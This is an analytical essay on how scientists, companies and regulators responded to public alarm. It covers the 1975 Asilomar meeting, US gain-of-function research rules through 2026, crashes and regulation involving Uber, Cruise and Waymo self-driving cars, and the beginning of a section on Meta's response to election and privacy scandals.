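Admirers see Asilomar as a rare case of experts restraining themselves before anyone was hurt. Time's *Doomsday* found no similar case since 1939, when physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany. Walters contrasts the biologists' openness with officials' false assurances about the blood supply early in the AIDS epidemic.

Critics see the Asilomar meeting as a way to keep the decision among scientists. The organisers chose the guests, and the 16 reporters had to agree not to publish until the meeting was over. Baltimore announced at the start that human genetic engineering and military uses were not on the agenda. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, the MIT biologist whose class Mertz had taken, but left him out after he proposed to discuss such questions. Science for the People sent an open letter saying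 that the public must take part in the decisions, but the participants never formally discussed it. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause that both men had endorsed. When a co-author asked Cohen about the application at Asilomar, he refused to discuss it.

The record supports both readings. Scientists showed real restraint by giving up experiments they badly wanted to do, even though nobody outside the field was forcing them to. They were much less willing to share decision-making power with outsiders. Keeping the discussion technical may have helped them agree in three and a half days, but it also excluded the workers who washed the glassware and the people who lived near the laboratories.

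Citizens in Cambridge got to decide whether recombinant DNA research could continue there. They read the evidence for months, allowed the work to continue and asked for the technicians to be trained. Many scientists had feared that ordinary citizens would panic and ban the research.

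## Gain-of-function virus research since 2011

The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 were mostly postponing experiments that nobody had done. Influenza researchers agreed to a similar pause in 2012, after two laboratories had already made the viruses that alarmed people. Since then the US government has twice stopped funding this kind of research and has issued five sets of rules for it. The projects that lost funding are fairly easy to identify, but it is much harder to find out whether anyone handles dangerous viruses more carefully.

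### A disputed definition

In *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, Kuiken (2022) defines a gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. These mutations happen constantly in nature, which is one reason people catch influenza repeatedly. Scientists also make them deliberately, often to learn which changes might let an animal virus spread among people. The public argument is about a small part of this work that could make a dangerous germ deadlier or more contagious.

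There is no settled definition of which gain-of-function research is of concern. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for experiments that could produce a highly contagious and highly virulent human pathogen. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, uses the same term for any change to a microbe's traits that could raise the risk of human illness or death. Under that definition, the auditors included experimental self-spreading vaccines to protect African wildlife from Ebola, although the experiments did not make Ebola more likely to reach people.

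Official rules have also changed which research they cover. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* describes a 2014 pause that covered three kinds of virus. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers every biological agent that can cause harm.

| US rule | Experiments covered | Germs covered |
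|---|---|---|
| 2014 funding pause | Those "reasonably anticipated" to make a virus more harmful to mammals, or more contagious among them through the air | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses |
| 2017 review process | Those "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Germs that could cause a pandemic |
| 2026 funding ban | Those that seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society | Any harmful biological agent |

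To apply the phrase "reasonably anticipated," scientists have to predict the result of an experiment they are doing because they don't know the result. In January 2023, GAO asked the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH, to set a standard for the phrase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. HHS had not done so by December 2025.

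A laboratory can hardly refrain from an activity that nobody has defined. Scientists can redesign a project to fall just outside a narrow definition, while a broad one can stop work that few people would call dangerous. Critics have faulted American policy for both problems.

### The bird-flu pause

By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. H5N1 sometimes infects people who handle poultry, but it does not spread easily between people. The teams identified changes that might allow it to. The research was meant to help prevent a pandemic, but critics feared that an accident, or someone misusing the published papers, might cause one.

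H5N1 researchers then voluntarily stopped gain-of-function work for about a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed in January 2013 and that the US government released new rules for H5N1 and other pathogens the next month. The government had already issued a policy in 2012 on "dual use" research, meaning useful work whose results someone could also use to do harm.

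The pause set scientists back a year in a competitive field, so it was a real sacrifice. But a pause reduces long-term risk only if something has changed when the work resumes, and the clearest change in 2013 was the government's new rules. The researchers had not agreed on which experiments were too dangerous to do at all. By October 2014 Fouchier had approval for more studies of this kind, on the H5 and H7 strains of bird flu.

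### The 2014 accidents and the funding pause

In 2014, US government laboratories had one accident with anthrax and another with bird flu. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* describes them as signs that safety was far from adequate even at the most respected laboratories. A few months later, on 17 October, the government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

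The remedy did not fit the accidents very well, because workers had mishandled germs and the government responded by restricting a type of experiment. The pause did not cover anthrax. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of this research, gives the best argument for responding that way. He says that accidents come from human mistakes rather than faulty engineering, and that an infected worker who walks out of the building spreads a virus better than a leak does. If people will always make mistakes, better equipment can't make the most dangerous viruses safe, and the only reliable precaution is to abandon the experiments that create them rather than do them more carefully.

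The pause affected 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them, one by one. According to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, the ten concerned influenza or MERS, and the NIH's director, Francis Collins, called the other 11 "probably obsolete" by the time the pause ended in December 2017. Since the government let nearly half of the projects go ahead after a second look, either the pause was too broad or the exemptions were too generous.

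Laboratories seem to have complied. Kawaoka told Greenfieldboyce (2014) that he would start no new projects and would consult the NIH about ongoing experiments. Researchers on two paused projects kept their grants and spent the money on other research, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a list kept by the health department's preparedness office. These scientists changed what they studied because their funder told them to. We can't tell from this whether they also became more careful with the viruses they kept using.

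When the pause ended, HHS began reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. Scientists had to show that no equally effective and less dangerous method could answer their question, and officials had to judge that the benefits justified the risks. Lipsitch called the process "a small step forward" but saw a loophole. Some questions, such as whether a natural strain could evolve to become highly contagious, "can uniquely be answered with dangerous experiments", so a scientist who asks one will always be able to show that no safer method would work. Collins did not consider the new policy a particularly significant change.

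By July 2025 HHS had reviewed four projects in this way. Researchers changed or removed parts of three to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no money. For two of the four, reviewers recommended changes to reduce the risk and increase the benefit. These are the clearest examples of oversight altering an experiment rather than just delaying it.

Four department-level reviews is a very small number, though. NIH officials told GAO that between late 2017 and mid-2024 the agency supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on the germs and toxins listed in the dual-use policies. Most of that work would not have made a germ more dangerous, so the low number doesn't prove that scientists evaded review. A committee at the NIH's infectious-disease institute decided which proposals needed the department's review, and it gave researchers the option of modifying or removing the work in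 question. The four reviews don't include scientists who took that option. Some may have concluded that the experiment was unwise, and others may simply have wanted to avoid a long delay. Outsiders can't easily count these cases or tell the motives apart, because HHS publishes the results of the four reviews but, GAO found, does not share other key information about its agencies' risk reviews with the public.

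### COVID-19 and two new policies

The Covid-19 pandemic caused much greater alarm, and people still disagree about how it began. Some believe the virus came from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese laboratory that had received American money to study bat coronaviruses. Others think the evidence points to infected animals. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) found no outbreak identified in the literature it reviewed as definitely resulting from gain-of-function research. One of the eight experts it interviewed thought such research had caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt".

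In April 2020 the British tabloid press reported on a US grant that supported the Wuhan laboratory, and a Republican congressman took up the story. On 17 April President Trump promised to end the grant. Two days later, according to AIP, an NIH official told EcoHealth Alliance, which held the grant, to stop all payments to Wuhan.

Political pressure also ended a $125 million project to gather viruses from animals in several parts of the world. The NZ Herald reports that the government cancelled it in 2023 at the demand of two Republican senators. The Spokesman-Review reports that the researchers had spent about $7.6 million on the first phase. An earlier programme of the same kind had found about 1,200 new viruses. Collecting wild viruses can also infect people, but it is different from enhancing them, and the people who raised the alarm did not distinguish between the two very carefully.

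The rules for enhancement changed more slowly. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that brought more experiments under special review. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that it was narrower than an earlier proposal. Both camps mostly liked the policy. Lipsitch gave it an A minus when he spoke to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), although he complained that the public would still learn too little about the research under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist who has warned against impeding useful virus research, was also largely positive.

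That compromise was due to take effect in May 2025. The same month, Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told the White House science office to write stricter rules. The NIH suspended funding in June. It also withdrew its first notice about the order within weeks of issuing it, which the University of Maine had to explain to its researchers in *DURC and PEPP* (2025). Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report, says that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. Some of the others were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. A drug-resistant strain of tuberculosis could still do a lot of harm, but the disease is very different from the fast-moving pandemic people feared.

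The replacement took more than 14 months. The policy of 20 July 2026 forbids federal funding for any experiment that meets its definition, even if the benefits seem to outweigh the risks. Officials may still weigh medical benefits when they decide whether the definition applies. The seven outcomes in the definition include making a germ more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which species it can infect and bringing back an extinct one. If a project might meet the definition, a new review body must confirm that it does not before an agency can fund it.

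The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance and universities until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review body are in place. In September, two biosafety specialists were still collecting opinions on what the guidance should contain, according to the Pandora Report (2026). Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter controls for years, said officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

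### What changed at the bench

Accident reports would be better evidence of how people behave than figures for paused and suspended projects, which describe funding decisions. Under the current rules, as summarised in a table of proposed changes (NIH 2026), institutions must report significant accidents and illnesses within 30 days. They must immediately report definite exposures in laboratories at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four levels, and both definite and possible exposures at levels 3 and 4.

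These duties come from the recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976, and they still apply only to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material at institutions the NIH supports. They may therefore not apply when a researcher catches an unmodified virus, though separate federal rules cover some of the most dangerous germs. The public can read the reports only by making a freedom-of-information request.

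In August 2026 the NIH proposed to replace the guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) says that the new policy would cover all biohazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research. Institutions would have to use a standard form to report every incident at the two highest safety levels. This would make laboratories easier to compare, although a laboratory that reports more accidents may just be reporting more honestly.

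GAO has also recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including privately funded ones. By December 2025 the government had not assigned that job to anyone, though it had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations that GAO made on laboratory safety and security over a decade. That count suggests real administrative effort, but it doesn't show whether accidents fell.

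Since June 2025, institutions with NIH funding for recombinant research have had to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees. This may produce better evidence, because outsiders can now check whether a committee ever delays or rejects a project, which is a fair test of whether it has the power to stop one.

Scientists also have reasons to keep accidents quiet. Texas A&M University's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) warns that a major accident could erode public support for the life sciences, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. A laboratory director who believes this will probably try harder to prevent accidents, but may also hesitate to report minor ones, as TEPCO hesitated to announce its tsunami estimate.

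The 2026 policy also gives scientists reasons both to report a banned result and to hide it. Scientists who unexpectedly produce one must stop at once and tell their funder within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they and their university can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. This penalty is a strong reason to report a result that somebody else is likely to discover. When discovery is unlikely, the scientist must weigh a small chance of a severe penalty against the certain loss of the experiment. These incentives make concealment plausible but are not evidence that it has happened.

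The new review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not gain-of-function research. These audits can catch false declarations but not safety lapses in the lab, such as a torn glove. The policy tells lead scientists to make sure their staff are properly trained, but the compulsory yearly course is about recognising banned research rather than handling germs.

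There is better evidence that some scientists gave up sensitive work. Nearly two dozen virologists told reporters in 2023 that their profession was retreating from it, according to an article carried by the NZ Herald. Some had stopped proposing such experiments because their plans sat for so long in opaque government reviews. One virologist, Troy Sutton, said health officials had mentioned the controversy over the laboratory-leak theory when they advised him to do different experiments.

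Scientists who agree to talk to reporters are not a random sample, and there is no record of the experiments that scientists decide not to propose. The interviews therefore can't show how much research was given up, or whether it was the dangerous part. A slow, unpredictable review discourages scientists with fairly safe projects about as much as those with reckless ones.

Some of the virologists spoke anonymously because they feared for their funding or careers. Scientists who spoke publicly about the pandemic received death threats. People who speak out can face this kind of hostility whether or not they are careless, so it gives them more reason to keep quiet than to make their laboratories safer.

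### Did restraint fail, or did alarm?

Critics of the research think virologists had their chance to restrain themselves. The 2012 pause began only after the worst experiments were finished, and it ended without a decision to give any of them up. The 2017 process relied on scientists and their funders to identify which projects needed review, and both had an interest in the work continuing. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, objected that the process did not even require the benefits to exceed the risks. Critics therefore want outsiders to decide. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create an independent board with power over federal funding, and a committee sent the bill to the full Senate in September 2025.

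Virologists reply that alarm has stopped useful work without making the rest any safer. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) says the new policy's broad categories will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in facilities and training instead of taking the risk of a ban.

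Experts disagree about how useful the work was. Seven of GAO's eight experts agreed that gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven thought the advances were only incremental. They split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. The microbiologists' society has reported that it knows of no laboratory infection from this research. That is somewhat reassuring, but it gives little evidence about the risk of the very rare accident that critics fear.

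The critics are right that voluntary restraint was brief, and the virologists are right that the government stopped work that hardly anyone had feared. The virologists' complaint about safety is less persuasive to anyone who agrees with Lipsitch that no laboratory can do these experiments safely enough. On that view the government should stop such experiments, but the tuberculosis projects suggest that it often stopped the wrong work.

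The 2026 ban also did not stop all of the dangerous experiments, because it applies only to federal money. A private laboratory that takes no federal money may still do them. The policy warns only that a lack of proper oversight could count against the laboratory if it ever applies for a federal grant.

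## Self-driving cars since 2018

Outsiders can check how self-driving car developers behave more easily than they can in most other industries that frighten people. Their cars' mistakes happen on public streets and are recorded by the cars' own cameras, whereas outsiders can rarely watch what happens in a virus laboratory. Crashes are common enough to count, and since 2021 a federal order has required American operators to report them. A state such as California can also withdraw a company's permit.

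Uber, Cruise and Waymo all developed self-driving cars when most people did not want to ride in them. Uber gave up its self-driving unit after one of its cars killed a woman in 2018. Cruise lost its driverless permits in California in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, later closed the robotaxi business. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, still carries passengers in more than a dozen American cities. Public alarm may have made Waymo more careful, or Waymo may have been careful already and survived for that reason.

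### How afraid people were

AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. Korosec reported in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018) that fear was falling before the Uber death and then rose. The later figures below come from Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) and *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*, and InsideEVs.

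| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018, after the Uber death | 73% |
| Early 2019 | More than 70% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023, before the Cruise accident | 68% |
| 2025 | 61% |

The largest rise, between 2022 and 2023, came before the Cruise accident, so that accident cannot explain it. Fear also hasn't closely followed the cars' safety record. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis between 2019 and 2025, while Waymo's cars were building up a good record. Bishop's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 71% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 5% had ever done so. Of those who had, 40% were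 very or extremely comfortable with it, compared with 5% of everyone else. Some of that gap must exist because frightened people avoid riding in driverless cars.

All three companies faced this general fear, so it cannot explain why they behaved differently. Anger at particular companies varied more, and Cruise was a target in San Francisco before its accident. In summer 2023 protesters there disabled its cars with traffic cones, and fire and city officials objected to its expansion. In August the state had Cruise halve its fleet.

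### Uber

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents.

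Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, never as a pedestrian. After each change it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not programmed the system to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to expect them.

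About 1.2 seconds before impact, the system determined that a crash was imminent. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid hard stops for false alarms. By then braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. When a British research centre later re-enacted the crash with a dummy, an ordinary Volvo of the same model either missed the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

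The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. But people are very bad at watching for failures in a machine that seldom fails, and the NTSB found that Uber had not done enough about this. In autumn 2017 the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras on the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, so its managers already knew about the problem.

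Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and attributed several contributing causes to Uber's poor safety culture. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described Uber as "an organization that unfortunately did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

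Uber stopped testing on public roads in every city the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state a week later. When Uber resumed in December 2018, it had made these changes:

- Two trained people rode in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the one at the wheel looked away for several seconds.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber's own system no longer delayed braking.
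- A new safety department, led by someone with a long background in safety management, took over training and operational safety from the operations staff.
- Any employee could ask for testing to stop because of a safety concern.

Uber also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour, at which a car has about 31% as much kinetic energy. It resumed testing only on a one-mile loop near the unit's headquarters in Pittsburgh, and had not expanded beyond it by November 2019, nearly a year later. In Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided hitting Herzberg. This was a fairly easy test to pass, since the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent.

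Hardly any of this was compulsory. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test, federal guidance was voluntary, and the NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. Uber gave up most of its testing for well over a year, although it was racing other companies and had been trying to go faster a few months earlier. This was real caution by the tests of cost and of power to stop the work. But public anger was only one possible cause. Engineers learned from the death what was wrong with the system, federal investigators pointed out faults in meetings, and Arizona had shown that a state could shut the company out.

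Nobody can say whether the caution would have lasted, because Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020. In May 2019 the company expected its new system for managing safety risks to take four to five years to introduce fully. In August 2020 it promised to publish more about safety. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) called this Uber's first major attempt to answer critics since the NTSB's verdict. That December Uber handed the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invested $400 million in Aurora in return for a stake. The unit was losing a great deal of money, and the pandemic had hurt Uber's main business, so Uber might well have given up the unit even without the accident.

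### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, according to Cruise, and the car then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise and General Motors hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate what Cruise had told people after the accident. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, as Rogerson reported in *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (2024). They found that Cruise had intended to play the whole video at every meeting with regulators. A poor connection prevented this in some meetings, and the company sent the video in the following weeks, according to Fortune (2024). But Cruise's staff never said aloud that the car had dragged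 the woman, preferring to let the "video speak for itself". Two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to miss.

Cruise gave journalists less information, showing them an incomplete video. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) quotes an internal message from a spokesman, Aaron McLear: "We have no obligation to share anything with the press."

Fear of the public's reaction clearly influenced what Cruise told the press. The lawyers concluded that the company was fixated on shifting blame to the human driver, who had indeed caused the first collision and fled. Blaming the driver was more persuasive if Cruise left out what happened next, for which it alone was responsible. Unlike TEPCO, which had kept quiet about a danger that might frighten people, Cruise was slow to mention something its car had already done.

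The regulators' case is harder to judge. Cruise planned to show them the full video, which suggests that it was not determined to hide the dragging. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) reported that the lawyers found no intentional deception. But if Cruise wanted regulators to know, it could have told them in one sentence. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, an "us-versus-them mentality" and a basic misunderstanding of what regulators need to know. These explanations are plausible, but Cruise and General Motors were paying for the investigation. News reports about it also need some caution. Luu read five of them, skimmed the original report, and thought that four of the writers had probably not read it.

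Federal prosecutors took a harsher view than the lawyers. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving the federal vehicle safety regulator a false accident report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. A bad internet connection does not explain an omission from a written report that the law required. The main weakness of compulsory reporting is that the company writes the report, and the regulator learns of an omission only if there is other evidence, such as the video in this case.

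California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the accident, and the state's Public Utilities Commission also stopped its service. By January, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive. Cruise offered the utilities commission a settlement on 5 January, before the lawyers' report came out (Cruise, 2024). It eventually paid the commission $112,500 and the federal safety regulator $1.5 million.

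With the criminal fine, the penalties came to about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so fines of that size were little incentive to be honest. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer run its service in its home city. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The accident was only part of the reason, but it had set Cruise back a year while Waymo kept growing. Cruise might have lost the permits even if it had been honest, since a car driving off with a person beneath it is alarming in any case.

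### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it. The Waymo crashes come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, requires from every operator of automated cars. The human figure comes from police records in the same areas, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. Many human crashes never reach the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match.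 This adjustment favors Waymo only slightly. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

The reduction in injury crashes varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but its figures imply only about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The difference is strong evidence of an improvement, but there are too few crashes to measure its size precisely, and deaths alone are even rarer. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) make a similar point about catastrophic crashes and add that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

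An outside study found a somewhat smaller benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The 68% reduction is not directly comparable with the earlier figure because the study counted different kinds of crash. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as the exception, but by Waymo's own count, injury crashes there were 84% lower. The institute has some connection to Waymo, which quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

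Waymo's claim that it shares its safety data voluntarily is partly true. It has to report crashes, but the federal reports do not include the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo goes beyond the law by publishing its mileage and a list that links its figures to the federal reports, so that researchers can repeat the calculation. We would expect any company with good numbers to do the same, so this openness is weaker evidence about Waymo's character than the numbers are about its cars.

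The company has also recalled its software several times, which usually means sending the cars an update. The first recall, in February 2024, came after two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other as a tow truck pulled it backwards. Waymo had already corrected its cars before it filed the recall. It issued another in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, a problem federal investigators were already looking into. Waymo appears to have made the first correction on its own initiative and the later one at least partly in response to pressure.

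### The freeway suspension

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where the company had its worst trouble with regulators in 2026. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 where workers and equipment were present, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles in San Francisco. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the DMV called the repeated intrusions an imminent hazard. The problem had come back after similar incidents in May led to a restriction and corrective steps.

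Waymo had been offering freeway rides in five areas, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California's order covered only the first two, and Waymo chose to stop in the other three. It lost some business by doing so. But a clip of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break was already circulating widely (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), so Waymo would have lost much more business if one of its cars had had an accident on a Phoenix freeway.

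Waymo deserves less credit for its own judgment because of this episode. Its record on city streets is very good, but after its first attempt to fix the construction-zone problem, it kept sending cars onto freeways until a regulator made it stop. Waymo was the most careful of the three companies, and it still benefited from outside oversight.

### Did Waymo learn, or was it already careful?

Robotaxis as a group could become safer without any company changing its behaviour. Suppose three companies drive the same distance and have one, three and five injury crashes per million miles, for an average of three. If public alarm forces the two worse companies out of business, the average falls to one, even though the remaining company drives as it did before. A fall in the industry's average is therefore not enough to show that companies have become more careful.

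We have to follow one company over time to tell learning from selection. Uber did learn, at least for the two and a half years before it gave up its self-driving unit. For Waymo, the evidence points more towards selection. In 2013 Google, which then ran the project, let employees try a system that drove on freeways but needed a person ready to take over. Cameras recorded some of them napping or playing with their phones, and Google dropped the idea. Waymo's chief executive described this in 2017, some months before an Uber operator's inattention contributed to Herzberg's death. Waymo still used human operators in its test cars, so it still faced some of the risk, but it had recognised the danger without a death or public outcry to prompt it.

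Waymo's crash figures show no jump in safety after the Cruise scandal either. An earlier company analysis, covering 7.1 million driverless miles up to October 2023, found about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, close to the 2026 figure of 82%. Waymo has since moved into new cities, and staying equally safe while growing so fast may have taken extra care. Still, Waymo's cars were already much safer than human drivers when Cruise's accident happened.

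These figures cannot show whether the Tempe death affected Waymo, because the company had hardly begun to carry passengers without a human driver in 2018. It may well have become more cautious that year. Safety alone also did not determine which companies survived. Alphabet could afford years of losses, while Uber gave up its unit after making it more careful.

Alarm can still make a technology safer through selection. If angry voters and officials remove dangerous operators, fewer people get hurt, even if the remaining companies have learned nothing. This works only where someone can tell which operators are dangerous, which crash reports and permits make possible for cars. Before 2018, Arizona had very little such information about Uber.

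### Does fear cost lives?

People who want self-driving cars on the road sooner can use Waymo's figures to argue that public alarm leads to injuries by delaying the cars. If the company's estimate is right, every million miles that its cars drive in place of people prevents about 3.1 injury crashes (3.77 − 0.67). Public fear that kept its cars from driving 100 million miles would therefore cause about 310 extra injury crashes. Such crashes draw little protest because human drivers cause them one at a time and each looks like ordinary bad luck.

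The calculation is sound for Waymo in 2026 but not for Uber in 2018, whose cars could not predict that a person might cross in the middle of a road. Slowing Uber down probably protected people. The public then had little more than companies' assurances to go on, so it was reasonable to be suspicious of self-driving cars in general.

Fear of self-driving cars is less reasonable now that there are hundreds of millions of miles of driving to examine, yet people's comfort with robotaxis has fallen. This is the best evidence for the objection, since fear that doesn't reflect the safety record will keep some people out of the safer car. It is unclear how many, because Waymo has found enough willing passengers to keep expanding, and many people who tell pollsters they would be uncomfortable live where no robotaxi operates.

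Regulators have drawn finer distinctions than the polls. California barred Cruise from running cars without a safety driver anywhere in the state, but it barred Waymo only from freeways and let it keep driving in the city, where the evidence of safety is good. A passenger who takes a slower Waymo along city streets loses a few minutes, while one who chooses to drive on the freeway instead may face more or less risk. Waymo's comparison does not cover freeways, so it cannot be used to determine which.

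## Social media since 2016

Social media harms, such as a teenager losing sleep over Instagram, aren't reported to regulators the way robotaxi crashes are, and much of the best evidence about them comes from the companies' own research. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and was called Facebook until October 2021, has faced alarm over election interference, privacy, political censorship and children's mental health. These alarms came at different times, so we can see what happened to some of its safety measures once the pressure changed.

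### Elections and Cambridge Analytica

Shortly after the 2016 US presidential election, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a pretty crazy idea" that false stories on Facebook had influenced the result. A year later the company told Congress that posts from a Russian propaganda operation might have reached 126 million Americans. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that had worked for Donald Trump's campaign, had obtained data on Facebook users without their consent. The data covered up to 87 million people and came from a researcher whose app Facebook had allowed on its network. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Meta $5 billion over the scandal in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026).

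Meta responded mainly by hiring. In late 2017 it promised to double the number of people working on safety and security from 10,000 to 20,000, and by the end of 2018 it had about 30,000. Roughly half of them reviewed posts. Others worked on its integrity teams, where engineers, researchers and policy staff look for fake accounts, false news and hate speech and design ways to reduce them. Zuckerberg warned investors that the spending would significantly affect profits. Meta's operating margin fell from about 50% of revenue in 2017 to 45% in 2018, but other costs also rose, and total profits still grew.

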